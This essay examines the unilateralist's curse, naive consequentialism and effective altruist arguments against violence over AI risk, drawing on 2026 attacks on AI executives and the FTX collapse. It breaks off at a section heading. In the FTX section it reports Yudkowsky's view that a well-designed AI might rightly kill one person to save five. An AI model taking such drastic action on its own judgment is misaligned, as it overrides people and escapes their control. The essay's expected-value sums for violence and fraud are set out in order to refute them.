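# The unilateralist's curse and effective altruist norms against drastic unilateral action on AI

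## Why people who fear extinction from AI are asked about violence

Some people believe that advanced AI may kill everyone. They include scientists who helped create the technology, campaigners who want to halt it, and many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Critics, journalists and friends often ask them whether this belief implies that they should use force to stop AI.

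Writers in and around effective altruism almost always reject violence, and two of their reasons have become standard. The first is the unilateralist's curse, a formal argument that when many well-meaning people can each act alone, they will act too often. The second is a warning against naive consequentialism, which means trusting one's own calculations of good and bad outcomes too far. Effective altruists restated this warning after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

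Sceptics ask about violence to test whether people who fear extinction from AI are sincere. Nobody in the movement is attacking data centres, they reason, so perhaps nobody really believes the prediction. Worried critics accept that the belief is sincere and conclude that someone who holds it will eventually attack something. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that a sincere believer would use force.

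### Effective altruism and the fear of extinction

Effective altruism took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford. Its early followers mostly compared charities by how many lives a donation would save, for example by buying malaria nets. Some then applied the same method to the future. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent every later generation from existing, so even a small cut in its probability looked like an unusually good use of money. The philosopher Derek Parfit had made the underlying point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war.

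AI came to dominate this work because of fears about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The fear is that people will build it before they know how to give it acceptable goals. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) within the next hundred years at about one in ten.

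People outside effective altruism hold this view too. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Fortune (2026) mentioned this in an article about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction.

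### Why high stakes seem to permit extreme acts

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. For a consequentialist, killing is wrong because of what it leads to, not in itself. Most other moral views add constraints, which are rules against acts such as killing or fraud that hold even when breaking them seems to produce more good. Effective altruism doesn't require its members to be consequentialists, and many of them accept constraints, but surveys of the movement have found that most respondents lean towards consequentialism.

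Nobody knows the consequences of an act in advance, so people who reason this way usually compare acts by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this measure it is better than saving 50 lives for certain.

If an act would lower the probability of extinction by *d* and cause *c* deaths, and *N* lives are at stake, its expected gain in lives is *d* × *N* − *c*. With *N* at eight billion and *d* at only one in a million, the act would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so even if it caused 100 deaths, the expected gain would be 7,900 lives. In this calculation, a single death is outweighed by any reduction in risk greater than one in eight billion, and counting future generations makes that threshold far smaller. With numbers like these,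 *c* hardly affects the result, and the ordinary reasons for restraint seem to drop out of the calculation too.

This is the reasoning behind the question, and it depends almost entirely on *d*. The belief that AI may kill everyone concerns the size of the danger. It doesn't determine the value of *d*, or even whether *d* is positive. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 50% and also think that an attack on an AI company would leave that chance unchanged or raise it. If the attack raised the risk by one in a million, the formula would give a loss of 8,100 lives.

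The sum is also very sensitive to confidence. A person might be sure that the act would shift the risk by one in a million but unsure in which direction. At 60% confidence that it would lower the risk, the expected gain is 1,500 lives after subtracting the 100 deaths. At 50%, the expected loss is 100 lives. The break-even point is about 50.6%, so a difference in judgement too small for anyone to notice in themselves would turn a mass killing from forbidden to required. A larger *N* makes this worse by bringing the break-even point closer to 50%.

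A person needs several more beliefs to get from fear of extinction to the use of force, and someone terrified of AI can reject all of them. They must think that consequences alone decide what is right. They must also think that an attack would lower the risk, and that it would do more good than what they could do peacefully with the years a prison sentence would take away. Finally, they must think their own judgment on these questions is good enough to act on without anyone else's agreement.

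### What counts as drastic unilateral action

Violence is the central case of drastic unilateral action, which is a severe or irreversible step that one person or a small group takes without legal authority or wide agreement.

Sabotage is also a drastic unilateral action. A saboteur who damages a laboratory's equipment may intend to hurt nobody but can't guarantee it. Leaks can count too. An employee who publishes the weights of a powerful model (the numbers produced by training, which others can use to run the system) injures no one directly but can never take the weights back. Leaking evidence of wrongdoing is different where the law protects whistleblowers.

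Hunger strikes are a borderline case of drastic unilateral action. In September 2025 a few protesters went without food outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. A hunger strike is usually legal and mainly endangers the striker, but it is still a severe step, and a person can take it against the advice of everyone on their own side. An argument that rules out killing may well not rule out fasting, which matters when someone proposes a single principle for all drastic action.

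Lawful protest does not count as drastic unilateral action. Marches, lawsuits, resignations and election campaigns can be disruptive, but they work by persuading other people or by using powers that the law gives to everyone. Opponents of data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, have used these methods to stop or delay $64 billion worth of projects in the United States in two years, according to The Week's *AI*. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved a data centre, and New York State proposed a three-year moratorium on new data centre permits. Peaceful civil disobedience, such as sitting in front of an office door, breaks the law, but it is mild and ends when the protesters go home.

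Whether states may use force is also a separate question. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, called for an international ban on large AI training runs and argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was calling for states to enforce an agreement with military power, though critics often cite the article as a call for violence. A reader may find his proposal reckless, but someone can accept that governments may use force to uphold a treaty without accepting that a private citizen may use force without one.

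### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

For years the question was mostly a debating point, until November 2025, when staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices sheltered in place after a man allegedly threatened to attack them. Fortune (2026) listed the episode among the security incidents that preceded the violence of spring 2026. News reports linked the alleged threats to a co-founder of Stop AI, a protest group that describes itself as non-violent and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

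The most serious case began before dawn on 10 April 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw an incendiary device at two neighbouring San Francisco houses belonging to the head of an AI company, whom press reports identified as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The alleged attack set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. Almost an hour and a half later, the agent alleged, Moreno-Gama tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

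Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The statute counts incendiary devices as firearms. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California also said it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). California brought eight further charges, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). The alleged victims are Altman and a security guard at the house (Barr, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO*, 2026).

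Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. One of his lawyers had already called the case ["a property crime at best"](#), according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

The case is relevant to the question about force because of what the suspect allegedly wrote. Villalobos described a three-part document that police found on the suspect. In the first part, the writer urged others to kill AI executives and investors, and said that anyone who advocates such crimes must "lead by example". The second part, under a heading about "our impending extinction", discussed the danger of AI to humanity. The third was a letter to the chief executive, in case he survived. According to The Week, the suspect had previously posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the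 head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. His reported tie to the organised movement was limited to the public Discord server, an online chat forum, of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

If the allegations are true, the document combines a belief in extinction with a call for killing, as the worried critic predicts. It is less clear how much the document shows about the effect of the belief, because the prosecution and defense disagree about the state of mind of the suspect, Moreno-Gama. The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said that there was no evidence of mental illness and described someone who understood "what he believed his mission to be". The public defender Diamond Ward blamed an acute mental health crisis and said that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to the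 San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. If Ward is right on both points, Moreno-Gama held the belief peacefully for some time before the crisis changed his behavior.

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that by June police were also looking into whether Moreno-Gama had help. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows treatment in place of prosecution. The defence said it was not pursuing diversion for the time being, and that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the judge set the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether the evidence justifies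 a trial, for 19 August. Moreno-Gama still faced state and federal charges at that point, and the law presumes him innocent of all of them.

Other incidents from the same week are harder to interpret. Barr reported that gunfire had struck Altman's home days after the alleged firebombing, but OpenAI said the 12 April shooting was unrelated to Altman. On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that The Currency republished. The encounter ended without violence. If the man was telling the truth, he had come to deliver a warning, though staff could hardly have assumed that.

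By July, San Francisco police had responded several times to threats against employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). Liferaft, which monitors the web for corporate security departments, counted seven times as many threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February. The scale is hard to judge from a ratio alone, and Liferaft sells protection against the threats it counted. But spending also suggests that threats have increased. Nearly 40% of leading technology companies declared security costs for their executives in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier.

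Most of this anger seems to have little to do with extinction. Il Post traced it mainly to fears for jobs, the environment and social stability. In survey results that Fortune (2026) reported days after the April attack, 64% of Americans said that AI made them nervous, and nearly two-thirds expected it to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Someone who threatens an executive over a lost job or a new data centre is not acting on a calculation about humanity's survival, so arguments about expected value would not stop them.

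## How the unilateralist's curse works and how far it reaches

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces its argument with an imaginary case. Any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Each country studies the idea separately and asks only whether it would be good for the world. Nineteen conclude that it would do more harm than good. One disagrees and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1°C.

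The country that acted may have been as careful and well-meaning as the others. But it could act even though the other nineteen had decided against it, so the most optimistic country decided for everyone. In a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can carry out or block an initiative regardless of what the others think. The curse arises when each member in such a situation relies on their own estimate.

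One of the paper's real examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the nineteenth century, and almost nobody did. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, expecting that they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues imagined *N* agents, who could be people, companies or countries, all considering the same initiative. Its true value to the common good is *V\**, which is negative if the initiative would do harm. Nobody knows *V\**, so each agent estimates it with a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

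If the initiative is harmful, an agent holds back as long as their error is too small to make it look good, which means smaller than −*V\**. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is below *x*. One agent then holds back with probability *F*(−*V\**), and all *N* hold back with probability *F*(−*V\**)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The harm from an initiative with *V\** = −1 is then about the size of a typical error.

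| Agents able to act | Chance that someone acts, *V\** = −1 | Chance that someone acts, *V\** = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 74% |

At *V\** = −1, each agent judges correctly 84% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four agents wrongly judges the initiative to be good is about 50%. For the twenty countries in the geoengineering case, that chance would be 97%. At *V\** = −3, a single agent would make this mistake only about once in 740 tries, but at least one of a thousand agents probably would.

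Although the group often carries out bad initiatives, it almost never makes the opposite mistake of passing up a good one. For a good initiative with *V\** = +1, this happens only when all five agents underestimate it badly enough to reject it, or about once in 10,000 cases.

As the number of agents grows, the chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead approaches certainty. A note in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the paper, describes the one exception. If errors have a maximum size and the initiative's harm exceeds it, nobody will mistake the initiative for a good one, however many people consider it.

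The strength of the curse also depends on how independent people's errors are. A hundred people who all took their opinion from the same essay will make roughly the same error, so they behave more like one agent than a hundred. Counting them as a hundred separate judgments exaggerates the curse. It also exaggerates the value of consulting others, because people who share a mistake will confirm it for each other.

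### Auctions, bias and vetoes

The name comes from the winner's curse in auction theory. When several bidders estimate what an oil field or a painting is worth, the highest bid usually comes from whoever overestimated it most, so the winner tends to pay too much. As the number of independent estimates grows, their average gets closer to the true value, but the highest estimate gets further above it. With the normal errors used above, the highest of five estimates averages 1.2 above the true value, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2 above it.

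Real bidders make this mistake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) tabulates results from a 1994 laboratory experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which the average bid was 3.78, while fully rational bidders would have bid about 3. In a version designed so that no curse arose, the average bid was 2.03 and the rational bid was about 2. People overbid by a wide margin only when winning was a sign of lower value.

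The agents in the unilateralist model want what is best for everyone, unlike auction bidders, who want a bargain for themselves. They need not be biased either, since their estimates of an action's value are as likely to be too low as too high. Optimism would make the curse worse, but Bostrom and colleagues treated that as a separate problem. Pessimism could offset the curse in a small group, but in a large one somebody will probably still overestimate by enough to act, unless there is a limit to how far anyone can err.

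The same mathematics applies in reverse when one agent can block something that needs everybody's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues illustrated this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses. They also pointed to vetoes in the UN Security Council, though national interest explains some of those. If five agents each hold a veto over an initiative with *V\** = +1, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 58%, the same as the chance that at least one of five wrongly launches an initiative with *V\** = −1. Giving everyone a veto therefore replaces a bias toward action with a bias toward inaction. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, argued that people who silence others on behalf of a group may also be acting on an unusually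 large error.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a remedy called the principle of conformity. Under it, people who act for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act or block alone, by enough that the curse could be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. The principle doesn't specify how to achieve this, but the paper describes three ways, which suit different circumstances.

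The most obvious remedy is shared deliberation, in which the agents exchange evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, and ideally come to agree. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, gives an example. Ten organisations each judge a tricky initiative correctly 90% of the time, so if it is harmful, the chance that none of them launches it is only about 35%. If criticism from inside and outside each organisation cut the error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to 74%.

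The essay also extends the curse to initiatives that need two actors. With the original 10% error rate, the chance that at least two of the ten organisations favour the harmful initiative is still 26%, compared with 65% for at least one. Finding one ally therefore gives some protection, but much less than finding a majority.

Deliberation can fail because the agents don't know who the others are, or because they still disagree after hearing all the evidence. Discussion can also do the damage itself, as when scientists are deciding whether to reveal how to make a dangerous virus.

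An agent who can't consult anyone can still adjust their own estimate. A sensible bidder for a painting asks what it is probably worth *if* theirs turns out to be the highest bid, and offers less. The agent can likewise ask what the initiative is probably worth if they are the only one who favours it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated when to act for agents who expect initiatives to be worth zero on average, with true values spread as widely as the agents' errors. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above about 1.

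With four agents, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance that someone launches a bad initiative (*V\** = −1) from 50% to 9%, but cuts the chance that someone launches a good one (*V\** = +1) only from almost 100% to 94%. Large groups can be cautious because a very good idea will probably still impress at least one member strongly. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do this calculation in real life, where they rarely know how many other agents there are or how widely their errors vary.

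The third way is for people to defer in what they do while believing what they like. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that stops the most optimistic person from deciding will help, even one that leaves the decision to the tallest member of the group. More realistically, people can obey existing laws and customs, or hold a vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, they can imagine how a vote would go and follow that result. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

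In the earlier example of five agents and *V\** = −1, the harmful initiative goes ahead 58% of the time if each agent acts alone. That falls to 16% if the tallest agent decides, about 3% under majority vote, and just over 1% if the agents average their estimates and act on the result.

Law sometimes fails to prevent the curse. If each country regulates geoengineering for itself, deferring to national law leaves the decision to the most permissive country. Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledged that institutions can be biased.

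### Who should get a vote

A vote among the agents able to act is the simplest to define, since those agents are often easy to identify. But two of the three agents able to launch something might favour it while almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. In such a case, Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be morally better to count the views of the people affected.

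Restricting the vote to people who are able to act can also skew it. Some people lack that ability because they decided long ago that acting would be wrong and never acquired the means, so excluding them leaves an electorate with disproportionately many enthusiasts. But outsiders may lack crucial information that nobody can safely give them. For example, experts on a dangerous virus can't poll the public on whether to publish the details without revealing some of them. Bostrom and colleagues suggested in the 2013 draft that the experts could instead imagine how informed outsiders would vote.

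There is also a case for excluding some people who could act. If four countries agree to accept the result of a vote and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, it seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others. The paper left all these questions open. They matter because who gets to vote can reverse the result, as it does in the case critics of the principle raise most often.

### Mavericks and existing restraints

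Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War which showed that the American military position was hopeless. Most of the officials with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raised this case as an objection to their own principle and conceded that history may favour mavericks like him. Their 2013 draft also used the example of Galileo, and called it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to require him to obey the Church.

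"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives several replies to the objection that lone action has often done good. Successful mavericks are easier to remember than failed ones. In Ellsberg's case, a vote that included the American public might have favored the leak. And even if lone action has done more good than harm, that may be because people in the past were far too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The 2013 draft added that the mavericks may just have been lucky, since many separate gambles on science could have paid off together if they all depended on whether progress turned out well.

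The draft pointed out that the last two replies have different practical consequences. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was correcting for excessive deference, removing the curse is safe only where that deference has faded. Bostrom and colleagues thought it had largely faded in science, where originality now wins prizes.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people still conform by reflex and stay loyal to their group, that institutions still punish dissenters, and that better ways of doing things are hard to think of. A general principle of conformity would add to these obstacles, it says, so anyone who wants to stop an action should point to its specific harms. The essay's heroes of unilateral action include Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman.

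Those two examples are weaker than they look because Schindler and Tubman opposed Nazis and slaveholders, who did not share their goals and whose disapproval was no evidence that Schindler and Tubman had misjudged the common good. The model covers people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. One commenter made a similar point about Ellsberg, whose colleagues had helped to run the policy that the documents exposed. But this objection does not undermine the essay's point about existing restraints. How much extra caution people need because of the curse depends on how much they already show, which differs from one kind of act to another.

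Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory and asked where it matters in practice. He argued that institutions have often already dealt with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for development, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their ideas, but a market economy benefits from letting them try. Even in geoengineering, countries would probably negotiate for years before anyone acted.

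Armstrong named three areas where this protection is weak: rare disasters, which societies forget and fail to prepare for; poorly regulated fields, such as fuel additives in the 1920s, when companies put lead in petrol; and new technologies that no rules yet cover. He wrote that future AI belongs to all three. His argument is a reason for developers of new technology to take extra care. It is a much weaker justification for committing a crime, because the law is one of the institutions he credits with containing the curse.

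### What rational agents would do

The basic model assumes that agents are naive, meaning that each acts on their own estimate without asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong essay, adapts a 1998 voting model by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to show how much the basic model's results depend on this assumption.

Suppose several scientists have accidentally created a dangerous virus, and any one of them can publish the details. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a private impression, or signal, that is right with probability *p*. If everyone with a favourable signal publishes, one scientist's choice matters only when all the others have unfavourable signals and stay silent. With three scientists and *p* = 75%, the evidence in that case is two signals against one, and the chance that publication is good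 is only 25%, so a rational scientist would keep quiet even with a favourable signal.

If everyone reasons this way, however, everyone keeps quiet whatever they think, and silence stops being evidence of anything. A favourable signal is then a good reason to publish again. The way out of the loop is an equilibrium, a set of strategies that nobody could improve on by changing only their own. In the symmetric one that the essay derives, scientists with unfavourable signals stay silent and those with favourable signals publish with some probability *r*. Let *n* be the number of scientists, and *q* the confidence they need before publication is worth the risk. Then

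*r* = (*A* − 1) / (*p*(1 + *A*) − 1), where *A* = [*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))]^(1/(*n* − 1)).

With 15 scientists, 75% accuracy and a 50% confidence threshold, *A* is about 1.08 and *r* about 15%. Rational scientists would still publish a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive scientists, but their caution also leaves a beneficial paper unpublished 18% of the time. The rational group makes the wrong decision in 30% of cases and the naive group in 49%. A simple majority vote would be wrong in fewer than 2%, so even perfectly rational people do far better by talking to each other.

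When high stakes raise the required confidence *q* to the accuracy *p*, *A* falls to 1 and *r* falls to zero, where it stays for any higher *q*. If the scientists' signals are 75% accurate and publication is dangerous enough to require 75% confidence, nobody publishes. Everyone stays silent whatever their signal, so the silence of others carries no information, and a scientist's own signal can't lift their confidence above 75%. This holds even if all 15 have favourable signals. Pooling those signals would make it almost certain that publication was good, but the scientists would have to communicate to do so.

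### How people behave in practice

The essay cites research on US federal auctions in which firms bid very rationally, and suggests that real agents may be less naive than the model assumes. But those firms can learn from bidding repeatedly and losing money on their mistakes, while someone considering a single irreversible act can't practice in this way.

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested whether people act alone too often in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to realistic scenarios, and in others, members of the public played games for money. Participants usually did act alone too often. They tended to go ahead when their own evidence only slightly favored acting, even when others might know more.

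In one of the games, one of two boxes held a prize. The group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B, and each member had a private clue of known reliability. The larger the group, the more reliable a clue should be before anyone insists on B. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation fitted to the study's data, put the ideal threshold at about 75% reliability for three people and 97% for fifty. For small prizes, the threshold people actually used rose only from about 76% to 77%, so they were about as cautious as they should have been in groups of three but not nearly cautious enough in groups of fifty.

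Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes declined to act even when acting looked worthwhile, because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This reluctance usually wasn't enough to cancel the curse, but it did reduce excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

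## Naive consequentialism and the lessons drawn from FTX

The unilateralist's curse arises only when several people could each act on their own, so it gives no reason for restraint to someone who is the only person able to act. The warning against naive consequentialism applies even to that person, because it concerns the step from judging that an action would do more good than harm to taking it.

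### Judging acts and choosing them

Philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right or wrong, and a decision procedure, which people use to decide what to do. *Types of utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and colleagues, borrows a comparison with golf: the laws of physics govern the ball's flight, but a golfer doesn't calculate forces before swinging. Utilitarians, who are consequentialists that measure outcomes by well-being, can likewise believe that consequences make acts right or wrong and still make most decisions by following rules, such as those against lying, stealing and killing. They expect this to produce better results because calculation is slow and error-prone and the rules reflect a society's long experience. Chappell and his colleagues know of nobody who has defended calculating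 every decision.

Naive consequentialism means choosing each act based on one's own direct estimate of its consequences, without allowing enough for error, bias, indirect effects and the value of rules. Sophisticated consequentialists also judge acts by their consequences, but follow rules and habits they expect to produce better results than calculating case by case.

The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* distinguishes two mistakes that people call "naive". The first is to overlook less visible consequences, such as the loss of trust after a broken promise. The second is to let calculations of consequences guide every choice, when other motives would lead to better acts. Someone can count every indirect effect they can think of and still make the second mistake.

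### Stealing in order to give

Suppose the head of a financial company can secretly take $100 million of customers' money and donate it to a charity. They believe a dollar does *k* times as much good at the charity as it does with the customers. If the good that $1 million does for customers counts as one unit, the simple calculation gives a loss of 100 units and a gain of 100*k*. With *k* = 10, the fraud produces a net gain of 900 units.

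This leaves out detection. Say that if investigators uncover the fraud, a court takes the donation back and repays the customers, which cancels both the gain and the loss. The fraudster goes to prison and never makes the $200 million of honest donations they would have made later. Other donors are disgusted and withhold $300 million from the same charities. Those missing donations cost 500*k*, so if the probability of detection is *p*, the expected value of the fraud is

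100(*k* − 1)(1 − *p*) − 500*kp*.

With *k* = 10, that is a gain of 605 if the risk of detection is 5%, and a loss of 870 if it is 30%. The break-even risk is about 15%. Even this calculation makes the fraud look better than it is, since real courts rarely repay victims promptly and in full.

A more important cause hardly strengthens the case for fraud. With *k* = 1,000, the break-even point rises only to about 17%, because the donations lost in the scandal would have gone to the same cause, so higher stakes multiply the damage as well as the benefit. The exception is someone who thinks disaster is so close that the cause has little future left to damage. For them the 500*k* term shrinks, and fraud starts to look attractive again.

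The calculation also leaves out the chance that the reasoning is wrong. The 5% estimate comes from someone who wants the fraud to be justified. Suppose that of every ten people who reach this conclusion, one really faces a 5% risk and the other nine face 30%. The average result is then a loss of about 720. Someone who can't tell which group they are in should expect that loss, however convincing their own figures look. Chappell compares correcting for this to an archer who still wants to hit the target but aims to one side to allow for the wind.

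### Reasons to distrust the calculation

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary reason to expect such errors. Revolutionaries often sincerely believe that they would rule better than the people in power, and then abuse power themselves. He suggested that humans evolved this tendency because ancestors who had it left more descendants. If so, people run on "corrupted hardware", and the feeling that seizing power would help everyone is poor evidence that it would. His remedy is the seemingly paradoxical rule that, for the tribe's own sake, nobody should cheat their way into power or commit murder, even if the tribe would gain from it. He mentioned in passing that he did not go around "stealing from banks to fund my altruistic projects" either.

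He called this "reflective consequentialism", since the reason to follow the rule is still that breaking it tends to end badly. He therefore limited the rule to humans. In his view, a well-designed AI with no tendency to be corrupted by power might be right to kill one person to save five.

*Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* (2025), a LessWrong post, points out that people also have biases against breaking rules. Its example is someone who fears extinction from AI and hears a convincing argument that the best way to slow AI down is to publish alarming articles about its water use, even though they consider such articles misleading. Publishing them would bring little power and would damage their image of themselves as honest. They are probably biased against publishing, so Yudkowsky's "corrupted hardware" argument gives them only a weak reason to refuse. The post accepts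 that anyone tempted to assassinate a president and take his place should doubt their own motives. The argument is strongest when the act would bring power, status or revenge, and weaker when the act is a dull or humiliating lie.

Another danger comes from the goal of maximising the good. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to direct much of the movement's funding, wrote *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) two months before FTX collapsed. He argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless it is exactly the right thing. Effective altruists can't reliably define or measure the good they try to maximise. They also disagree about whether a future with more people in it is better or worse.

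Karnofsky considered the reply that anyone who maximised *correctly* would be honest and keep promises. He was inclined to agree, but doubted that the case was strong enough to convince nearly everyone. If 80% of utilitarians in the movement concluded that honesty was best and 20% didn't, the 20% would ruin trust for the rest, and honesty might then no longer be best for them either. He thought effective altruists generally behaved well, but more in spite of utilitarianism than because of it.

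Unlike those two arguments, which are about human error, moral uncertainty would give even someone who predicted consequences perfectly a reason for restraint. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it is "plausibly" wrong to do harm even when that would bring about the best outcome. In a 2024 podcast interview he put his confidence in utilitarianism at about 3%. He gave large shares of his confidence to the possibilities that no moral view is correct and that nobody has yet thought of the correct one, and split the remainder about evenly between consequentialist and non-consequentialist views.

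Someone with those beliefs has to allow that a moral constraint may be real, and if it is, a profitable fraud is seriously wrong for a reason that adding up the consequences leaves out. It is hard to say how much weight this possibility should get, because philosophers have no agreed way to weigh a broken constraint against a number of lives. If the promised benefit is large enough, even a small confidence in consequentialism could outweigh the constraint.

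Toby Ord included a list of things not to do near the end of *The Precipice*. He warned against irreversible unilateral action, such as radical geoengineering or publishing the smallpox genome, and cited the unilateralist's curse. He also warned against acting without integrity. He wrote that people feel licensed to do "whatever it takes" when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to respond, and that one person who acts on this feeling could damage the reputation of the whole cause.

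### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when MacAskill persuaded him over lunch that he could help animals more by earning a fortune and donating it than by working for a charity. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His wealth peaked at about $26 billion. He became one of effective altruism's largest donors, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to his FTX Future Fund.

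FTX was secretly passing customers' deposits to Alameda, which used them for risky trades. Much of what Alameda offered as security was a token that FTX had invented. In November 2022 Binance, a rival exchange, moved to sell its holding of the token. The token's price crashed, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX didn't have it. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

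FTX's collapse caused all the harms that the simple calculation had left out. The Future Fund could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankrupt company. The bankruptcy estate eventually repaid most customers, but it valued their holdings at November 2022 prices, so they missed the later rise in cryptocurrency.

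MacAskill responded within days, before the facts were certain. If there had been deception and misuse of funds, he wrote, the people responsible had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* reproduced much of the statement, including his claim that clear-thinking effective altruists should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He added that he was ashamed if goodwill towards his ideas had helped to launder fraud. He cited his own book, Ord's book and Karnofsky's essay as evidence that the norm was not new. Karnofsky later said that if he wrote the essay again, he would be less reassuring about how well the movement avoided the dangers of maximising.

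### Whether the fraud was a calculation

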